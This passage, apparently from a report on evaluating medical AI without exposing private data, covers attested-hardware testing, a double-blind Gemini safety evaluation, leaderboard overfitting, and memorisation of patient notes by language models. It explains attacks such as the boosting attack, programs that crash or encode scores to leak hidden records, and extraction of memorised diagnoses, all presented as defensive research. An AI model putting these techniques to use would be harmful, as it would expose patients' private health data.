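The attested machine cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, mostly because it had to work without one. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that compares the unprotected machine with the graphics processor. Protection roughly doubled the price, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get the same number of usable cores. It slowed the model by only about 10%.

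Graphics processors with built-in protection should remove most of this gap. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses them to cost as little as five times the unprotected price. Trask and colleagues, citing the chip's maker, NVIDIA, say the protection slows computing by less than 5%.

The lower score on general-knowledge questions shows a different problem, which is that companies may have to test a compressed model because the full one doesn't fit. The Cambridge system can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that it behaves the same. Part of the 7.5-point gap in the table may also be because the attested version could handle less text at a time.

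Unlike a plain score report, the system's signed report ties the result to hashes of the model and the test, and the machine posts it to a public log. Customers who later use the model on an attested machine can confirm that it is the model that was tested. Without this link, a company could have one model tested and sell another. Trask and colleagues point to a related abuse, in which a leading lab tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. A public log would expose this if the lab had to log every attempt.

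### MedPerf on encrypted machines

In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons introduced a version of MedPerf that runs on attested hardware (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). It uses Confidential Space, a Google service that combines protected Intel processors with protected NVIDIA graphics processors. Neither the hospital nor the developer can see both the scans and the model's code, and Google can see neither.

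Researchers in the FeTS brain-tumour project already use attested hardware to test models on private scans from several countries. One model in this work was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. That gap is a reason to test at many hospitals, and the hardware makes it easier to persuade developers to take part.

In the original design, the scans never left the hospital's own computers. Here the computing happens on Google's machines, so the hospital gives up physical control of the scans in exchange for a signed proof of what happens to them.

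### Testing Gemini with neither side seeing the other's secrets

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it described as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator can't see the model and the model's owner can't see the test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say previous evaluators relied on contracts and on promises not to keep logs. Trask and colleagues give the details in a technical report.

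Two organisations separately tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used questions from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The questions were requests for help with things like chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

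Google and AVERI followed roughly the seven steps above, using OpenMined's software to exchange and approve code. Whoever rents the machine has no special power over it except to turn it off. Google sent the weights to the machine, and AVERI sent encrypted prompts. AVERI then decrypted the model's answers and scored them itself. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

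The technical report describes how the test ran but gives no scores for Gemini, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

### How blind the double-blind test was

The technical report is more cautious than the announcement. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary components, and rewriting the model to use only open ones would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the list of permitted functions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

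This weakens the central guarantee, because the list exists to ensure that hidden code can't copy the prompts out of the machine. For the components that nobody outside Google could inspect, AVERI had to rely on the machine's other restrictions and on Google's good faith. The report contains no indication that any prompts leaked, but AVERI could not have ruled out a leak from the code alone.

Google's role in the verification is a second weakness. Its own services sign and check the report that is supposed to prove the machine is running the right software. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected hashes, but outsiders can't fully rebuild the system to compare hashes because the build process uses private signing keys.

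Trask and colleagues trust attested hardware on the assumption that the cloud operator and the chip maker won't collude against the user. In this test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation report. That left Intel and NVIDIA as the independent parties, and they don't inspect the code that handles the prompts. Google had little reason to steal the questions in a showcase. An evaluator with more valuable secrets, such as a government testing a model for cyberattack skills, would want someone else to run the cloud or at least verify the report.

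MedPerf uses the same Google service, but Google owns neither the hospitals' scans nor, in general, the models under test, so it has less to gain from looking at them.

The test also ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Larger models need many processors working together, and the connections between them have to be encrypted too. OpenMined warned in a 2024 paper that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of a model. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as the next milestone.

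Trask and colleagues say that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, as it had in 2024, so computing power is not the main obstacle for now. They hope that users will eventually be able to rely on something as simple as a web browser's padlock icon, without reading the technical proof.

A hospital could use the same design for the readmission test by sending its notes in place of the safety prompts. It would receive the model's predictions and compare them with the actual readmissions itself, so the company would see neither the notes nor the errors. But the hospital would need someone who can review the code and lawyers to negotiate with the company. If the company also kept some of its code hidden, the hospital would be risking patients' privacy, whereas AVERI risked only the safety prompts.

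### Cryptography without a trusted chip

Two-party computation removes the need to trust a chip maker. In the classic illustration, two millionaires exchange scrambled messages to work out which of them is richer without either learning how much the other has. A hospital and a company can use the same approach to run the company's model on a patient's scan, without the hospital revealing the scan or the company revealing the model's weights.

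Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, tested this on 1,149 chest X-rays from seven sites in the United States and India. They ran a standard neural network for diagnosing chest conditions both normally and with CrypTFlow2, a two-party system. Accuracy did not differ significantly for any diagnosis.

Two-party computation is computationally demanding because the two sides have to exchange data throughout the calculation, and larger models require more exchange. The X-ray network has about 8 million parameters. The Llama model that took 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens on the Cambridge team's attested machine has about a thousand times as many. Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly, a related technique, are orders of magnitude slower than attested hardware, according to Schnabl and colleagues. Two-party computation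 is therefore a realistic option for a hospital testing a small image classifier, but not yet for a commercial language model.

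## What leaks through scores, exported results and trained models

The hospital in the readmission contest returns scores so that the teams can learn from the contest. An enclave lets its users take out tables, and either may release a trained model. All of these outputs depend on the hidden records, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out part of what the records contain.

### How a team can overfit a test set it has never seen

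A team can tune its software to hidden notes using only the scores. Suppose the hospital scores programs by the share of 1,000 hidden patients they classify correctly. A team submits a program that answers "yes" or "no" by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the note has an even number of letters. On new patients the program would be right half the time, but on these 1,000 it might be right 52% or 48% of the time by luck.

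The team submits 100 programs, each with a different arbitrary rule, keeps the 50 or so that scored above 50%, and combines them in a final program that takes their majority vote. Each of the 50 matches the hidden answers slightly more than half the time by chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final program scores about 57%, although it has no real ability to predict readmission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this the boosting attack.

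How far the scores can mislead depends on whether the team uses earlier scores to design later submissions. Let n be the number of test cases and k the number of submissions. If the team fixes every submission before it sees any score, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n).

If we allow at most a 5% chance that any score is off by more than the bound, 1,000 test cases give a bound of 4.3 percentage points for one submission and 6.4 points for 100. When submissions don't depend on earlier scores, the error for k submissions and n test cases is of order √(log k / n), which grows very slowly with k. When they can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, reaching the order of √(k / n). The boosting attack achieves this even though only its final program depends on earlier scores.

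The table shows both formulas for n = 1,000, next to the expected scores of the arbitrary programs, which all have a true accuracy of 50%.

| Submissions (k) | √(ln k / n) | Best single arbitrary program | √(k / n) | Majority-vote program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 points | 54% | 31.6 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 points | 55% | 100 points | 71% |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the error grows, not its exact size. With 100 submissions, the attack gains 7 points, far fewer than the 31.6 its formula gives. But ten times as many submissions roughly triple its gain, as √(k / n) predicts, while the best single program gains only one more point. A larger test set reduces the error in both cases. With 10,000 notes and 100 submissions, the formulas give 2.1 points for the best single program and 10 for the attack.

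Few teams would submit arbitrary programs, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score does a milder version of the same thing.

### Telling the team less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again. Suppose the margin is one point and the team's best so far is 80. A program that scores 80.6 gets back 80, and one that scores 81.4 gets back 81, because the organiser also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. Most of the arbitrary programs would never beat the best so far by the margin, so the team couldn't tell which of them had been slightly lucky.

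The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), however the team chooses its submissions. For 1,000 notes and 100 submissions, this is 23 points, not much better than the 31.6 points given by √(k / n). For 10,000 submissions it is still only 25 points, whereas √(k / n) reaches 100 points at 1,000 submissions. The guarantee is therefore most useful in contests with many submissions. When Blum and Hardt simulated the boosting attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard gave a strongly biased score and the Ladder gave a nearly correct one. They also describe a version that sets the margin automatically, based on how much the errors of two submissions differ.

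Under the Ladder, an honest team that improves its model by half a point at a time sees no progress. The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed to keep the error down grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a "reusable holdout", in which the organiser checks the team's own estimate. The team first measures its model on the training data. If the hidden set gives a similar result, the organiser only confirms this. If the results differ, the team has overfitted, and the organiser returns a score with random noise added. The number of questions the organiser can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided the team does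 not overfit too many times.

This works when the training and hidden patients come from the same population. In the PhysioNet Challenge, the hidden recordings came from other hospitals, so even a good model could score differently on them than on the training recordings. The organiser would then have to answer most questions with a noisy score and would soon reach the limit.

### Submission limits, a final test and what happens in practice

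Most organisers use simpler rules. PhysioNet allowed ten scored entries in the official phase of its 2026 contest, and the mammography contest allowed nine on its leaderboard. Some organisers round the scores, but this gives little protection unless they round very coarsely, because the boosting attack still works when scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or about three percentage points for 1,000 notes.

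The most reliable rule is to hold back a second set of patients for one final test. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, splits its hidden data this way and ranks teams on the part not used for the public leaderboard, so a team's earlier scores can't bias its final one. If 25 teams each enter one model in the final test, though, the winner was still probably somewhat lucky. By the formula for fixed submissions, the largest error among 25 scores on 1,000 patients could reach 5.9 points.

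Blum and Hardt also looked for overfitting in a Kaggle contest in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. They rescored 1,785 submissions, using 3,600 cases for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. The 50 leading submissions scored slightly better on the private cases, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The Ladder ranked the teams almost exactly as Kaggle had.

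Blum and Hardt suggest that participants often check only whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best, which amounts to applying the Ladder voluntarily. One contest isn't enough to establish that this is typical, and a company selling a product has more reason to use leaderboard feedback to inflate its score.

Luck in the ranking itself seems common. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected the scores on 14 language-model benchmarks for the luck that usually helps a model rank first. The correction moved the top score by more than one percentage point on seven benchmarks, and on 12 the evidence was too weak to separate the leader from at least one other model.

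Developers can create this luck by testing many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta, the lab in the case Trask and colleagues cite, tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

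To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

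Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, so they had an interest in the result. However, the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their judgement. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit private versions, for example to three at a time. A hospital that runs a hidden test could adopt both rules without reducing patients' privacy.

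### Small counts, and tables that look safe separately

Exported results can also expose patients. The usual protection is a minimum cell size, such as N3C's limit of 20 people. The Czech national health data service normally hides or merges groups smaller than ten, according to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*. Norwegian prescription data in *County-level variation and trajectories in ADHD medication dispensing among Norwegian children* show every count below five as a 2. *Harmonising electronic health records for reproducible research* notes that British enclaves can differ on whether a researcher may publish a zero, which makes it harder to combine their results.

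Comparing two tables can reveal a patient's diagnosis even if both tables meet the minimum cell size. Suppose a researcher exports a table that counts 63 hospital patients with HIV. A week later the researcher limits the study to patients under 90 and exports a new table, which counts 62. A reviewer who looks at each table separately would approve both, because 63 and 62 are well above a typical minimum. But anyone who knows that the study had only one patient aged 90 or older can now tell that this patient has HIV.

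Readers can sometimes work out small counts from percentages too. The rates published for the 2021 CLPsych contest are enough to work out that the baseline found 7 of 11 people who had attempted suicide. A chart that plots the share of cases a model finds against its cutoff also leaks data, because it has a step for each patient with the outcome, at that patient's risk score.

OpenSAFELY guards against this by rounding every count. *Comparative effectiveness of BNT162b2 versus mRNA-1273 covid-19 vaccine boosting in England* rounded counts to 3, 9, 15 and so on, and drew its charts so that each step covered at least six events. In the HIV example, the tables would probably show the same number before and after the patient's removal. Rounding is not a complete defence, because removing one person changes the published number by six if the true count is at the edge of a band.

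Staff also vary in how carefully they apply such rules. *The challenges of replication* describes two English environments for health records. In Greater Manchester's, a second analyst had to check results before export, but the software did not enforce this. In NHS England's, an independent team checks exports.

### Error messages and logs

A developer can write a program to leak information from the hidden notes it runs on. For example, a developer who knows that a neighbour, aged 61 and with a rare cancer, is among the patients could write a program that looks for the neighbour's note and crashes if it mentions HIV. Even if the hospital withheld the log and reported only "failed" or "succeeded", the developer would learn whether the note mentions HIV.

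A score can leak more if the program is written to get a chosen number of answers wrong. A score on 1,000 cases has 1,001 possible values, so it can encode about ten yes-or-no facts. A hundred such scores could encode 1,000 facts, as many as there are answers in the test set.

No filter on the output can fully prevent this, because the score is what the hospital has agreed to send. The hospital can make it harder by limiting the number of runs, reading the submitted code, and choosing error messages from a short fixed list. The University of Washington's trial runs on synthetic records also help, because they give the hospital little reason to return more than a score from the run on real patients.

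### Differential privacy

Minimum cell sizes protect against the attacks that their authors thought of. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition from 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from a result, whatever else they know. It applies to procedures that add randomness. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

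P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

To publish a count this way, a steward adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and here has a scale of 1/ε. Suppose 12 patients with a rare blood disease were readmitted, and one may be a local politician. Without the politician, the count would be 11. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2, and the published number falls within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. Any published number is at most e^0.5 = 1.65 times as likely if the politician is in the group as if not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the politician was in the group can therefore become at most 62% sure of it from the published number.

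An error of 6 spoils a count of 12 but hardly matters for a count of 1,200. Scores on large test sets can also be protected with little noise. One patient can change the accuracy on 1,000 cases by at most 0.1 percentage points, so with ε = 0.5 the noise would usually stay within 0.6 points.

Someone who sees many noisy versions of a number can average the noise away. By the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive releases add up. Ten releases at 0.5 total 5, and e^5 is about 148, which is almost no protection. To return 100 scores within a total of 0.5, the hospital would have to use 0.005 for each, and the noise could then reach 60 points. More refined accounting gives a smaller total, but a steward still has to decide in advance how many results to release.

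The same noise also limits overfitting, and Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout relies on this. If a score hardly depends on any one patient, a team can't use it to tune a model to particular patients.

### What a model remembers: the first tests

British enclaves have traditionally let researchers export tables, graphs and statistical models, according to *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*. A simple statistical model has perhaps a dozen numbers, which a checker can read, but a language model has billions and may be able to reproduce notes it was trained on.

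In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on about 1.2 million notes from 27,906 patients in MIMIC-III. The notes contain no names, so the researchers gave the patients invented ones before training. They then used those names to try to recover the patients' conditions from the model.

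In the first test, BERT had to complete a sentence saying that a named person was a patient with some condition. It scored 61 at ranking the patient's true diagnoses above others, on a scale where 50 is chance. Ranking diagnoses by frequency alone scored 93, so the attacker would have done better without the model. Putting the patient's name in front of every sentence in the training notes raised BERT's score only to 62. A second program, trained to tell from BERT's internal numbers whether BERT had seen a name, did no better than chance.

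However, when the researchers had the model write freely, 23.5% of its sentences that named a patient and a condition gave a condition the patient really had, compared with 12.2% for a BERT not trained on the notes. The researchers could not tell whether the difference arose because the model had learned which conditions are common in intensive care. They advised others to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

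The test was easy for the model to pass. Only 0.3% of the sentences in MIMIC-III mention a patient's surname, and BERT is poor at generating text, the usual way to extract memorised passages.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer models, which write whole passages, memorise much more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 50 tokens of a text from their training data and counted how often they continued it word for word. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on MIMIC-III, reproduced runs of 30 tokens 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, a general model. Up to 87% of what models had memorised in medical training survived later training on other tasks, so developers can't count on further training to erase it.

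Li and colleagues also trained models to diagnose patients from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale's health system. The models became better at diagnosis but reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, such as identifiers. In a manual review of 200 outputs, 98 contained other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships. These results support PhysioNet's rule that models derived from MIMIC should carry the same access conditions as the data.

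Reciting a passage is harmful only if an attacker can prompt for it and connect it to a person. In the Yale study and others like it, the attacker already has the beginning of the note. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested attackers who know less. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 378,035 identifiable notes from family doctors and prompted it with different facts about a patient. They scored it on how well it identified six sensitive diagnoses:

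| What the attacker knows | Average score (50 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 53 |
| The same, and the name | 57 |
| The same, and some of the patient's medicines | 59 |
| Name, birth date, last visit, doctor and practice | 74 |

Given the facts in the last row, which an appointment reminder might show, the model scored 91 for abortion and 82 for HIV, and 96% of its answers contained text copied from the patient's notes. Scores on the same test were 22 points lower on average for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so most of what the model revealed came from memorized notes rather than guesses based on age or sex.

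Ronaghi and colleagues deliberately tested conditions close to a worst case. The notes still contained names, every patient had a sensitive diagnosis, and the model was trained on each note three times. More than a third of the text it copied was standard wording that revealed nothing. The result shows that such a leak can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would.

Leaks from de-identified codes look smaller so far. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV's diagnosis, drug and laboratory codes. Given only demographic details such as age, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses with scores of 55 to 62. With the first 50 codes from a patient's record, the scores rose to between 72 and 75.

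However, a correct prediction can come from medical knowledge rather than memorization. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed only falls and a short emergency visit, and nothing in the prompt explained that prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest changing a personal detail such as age and running the model again. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model has probably memorized that person's record.

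### Releasing a model trained inside an enclave

A negative result from a weak attack, like the first tests on BERT, is poor evidence that a model is safe to export, and a checker can't tell whether a model leaks data by inspecting it. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found no mature methods for checking trained models in the British enclaves it surveyed. N3C's former policy also lacked such methods and relied on researchers' own assurances.

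*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) introduces SACRO-ML, software that lets enclave staff test a model before release. The software first checks the settings the researcher plans to use for training. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into groups using a series of questions, and the usual settings allow a group of one. Such a tree is in effect a table with a count of one, so the enclave can set a minimum group size, as it does for tables.

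After training, the software attacks the model. In a membership attack, it tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data, which can reveal that person's illness if everyone in the data had the same one. In an attribute attack, it removes one value from a record, such as a diagnosis, and tries to recover it using the model. If it succeeds more often for people in the training data than for others, the model is leaking. Smith and colleagues look at the worst-affected individuals, because a low average risk can conceal a few patients who are completely exposed. They also give the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have, because nobody can control which attacks people will invent after the model is released.

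Enclave operators who are unsure about releasing a model have three safer options. They can keep the weights inside and export only the scores, which protects patients but prevents others from checking the model. They can let other approved researchers use the model inside the enclave, under the same rules as the data. Or they can require training with differential privacy, which limits how much each record can affect the weights and adds noise during training.

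The third option would allow an open release, but it doesn't work reliably yet. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on German hospital documents and counted how often the models produced patients' names. With ε between 2 and 8, differential privacy cut one measure of leakage on discharge summaries by more than 60%, more than any other method they tried. But training was unstable, results varied widely between runs, and some models began to produce repetitive text. An ε of 8 is also a weak guarantee, since e^8 is nearly 3,000.

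For these reasons, an enclave should treat weights trained on identifiable notes like the notes themselves. The case for release is stronger for models trained on de-identified codes, or for small models that withstand attacks like SACRO-ML's. A steward that releases weights can't take them back if someone later finds a better attack.

### When the test set is in the training data

Information can also leak in the other direction, from a test set into a model before the test. To measure how much this inflates scores, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 mathematics problems with solutions, then gave the models the test.

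With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training text, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had learned the answers but no mathematics.

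These models had at most 344 million parameters, and larger ones gained more from the same number of copies, so a commercial model might need fewer copies. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Making the model choose its words more randomly also weakened it, since one wrong word can disrupt a memorised solution.

By late 2026, contamination was turning up in published models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and had them continue. Some models wrote out other test questions in full, with the answers. The paper proposes publishing a second score that counts every leaked question as wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 15 of those 80 had leaked, its second score is 65. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of the 15 without the leak.

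It is harder to tell whether models have trained on medical records. *EarlyDx* (2026), a diagnosis benchmark built on MIMIC, cut radiology reports in half and had three language models continue them. It compared each continuation with the real second half and, because radiologists use many stock phrases, with a random report as a control. One model, whose weights are public, showed no sign of having seen the reports. Two proprietary models matched the real text slightly more often than the control, with a longest match of 12 tokens. This overlap is too small to prove memorisation, but the test can't rule out that the models had trained on the reports. The model with no sign of exposure was not the weakest of the three, so contamination alone can't explain the ranking.
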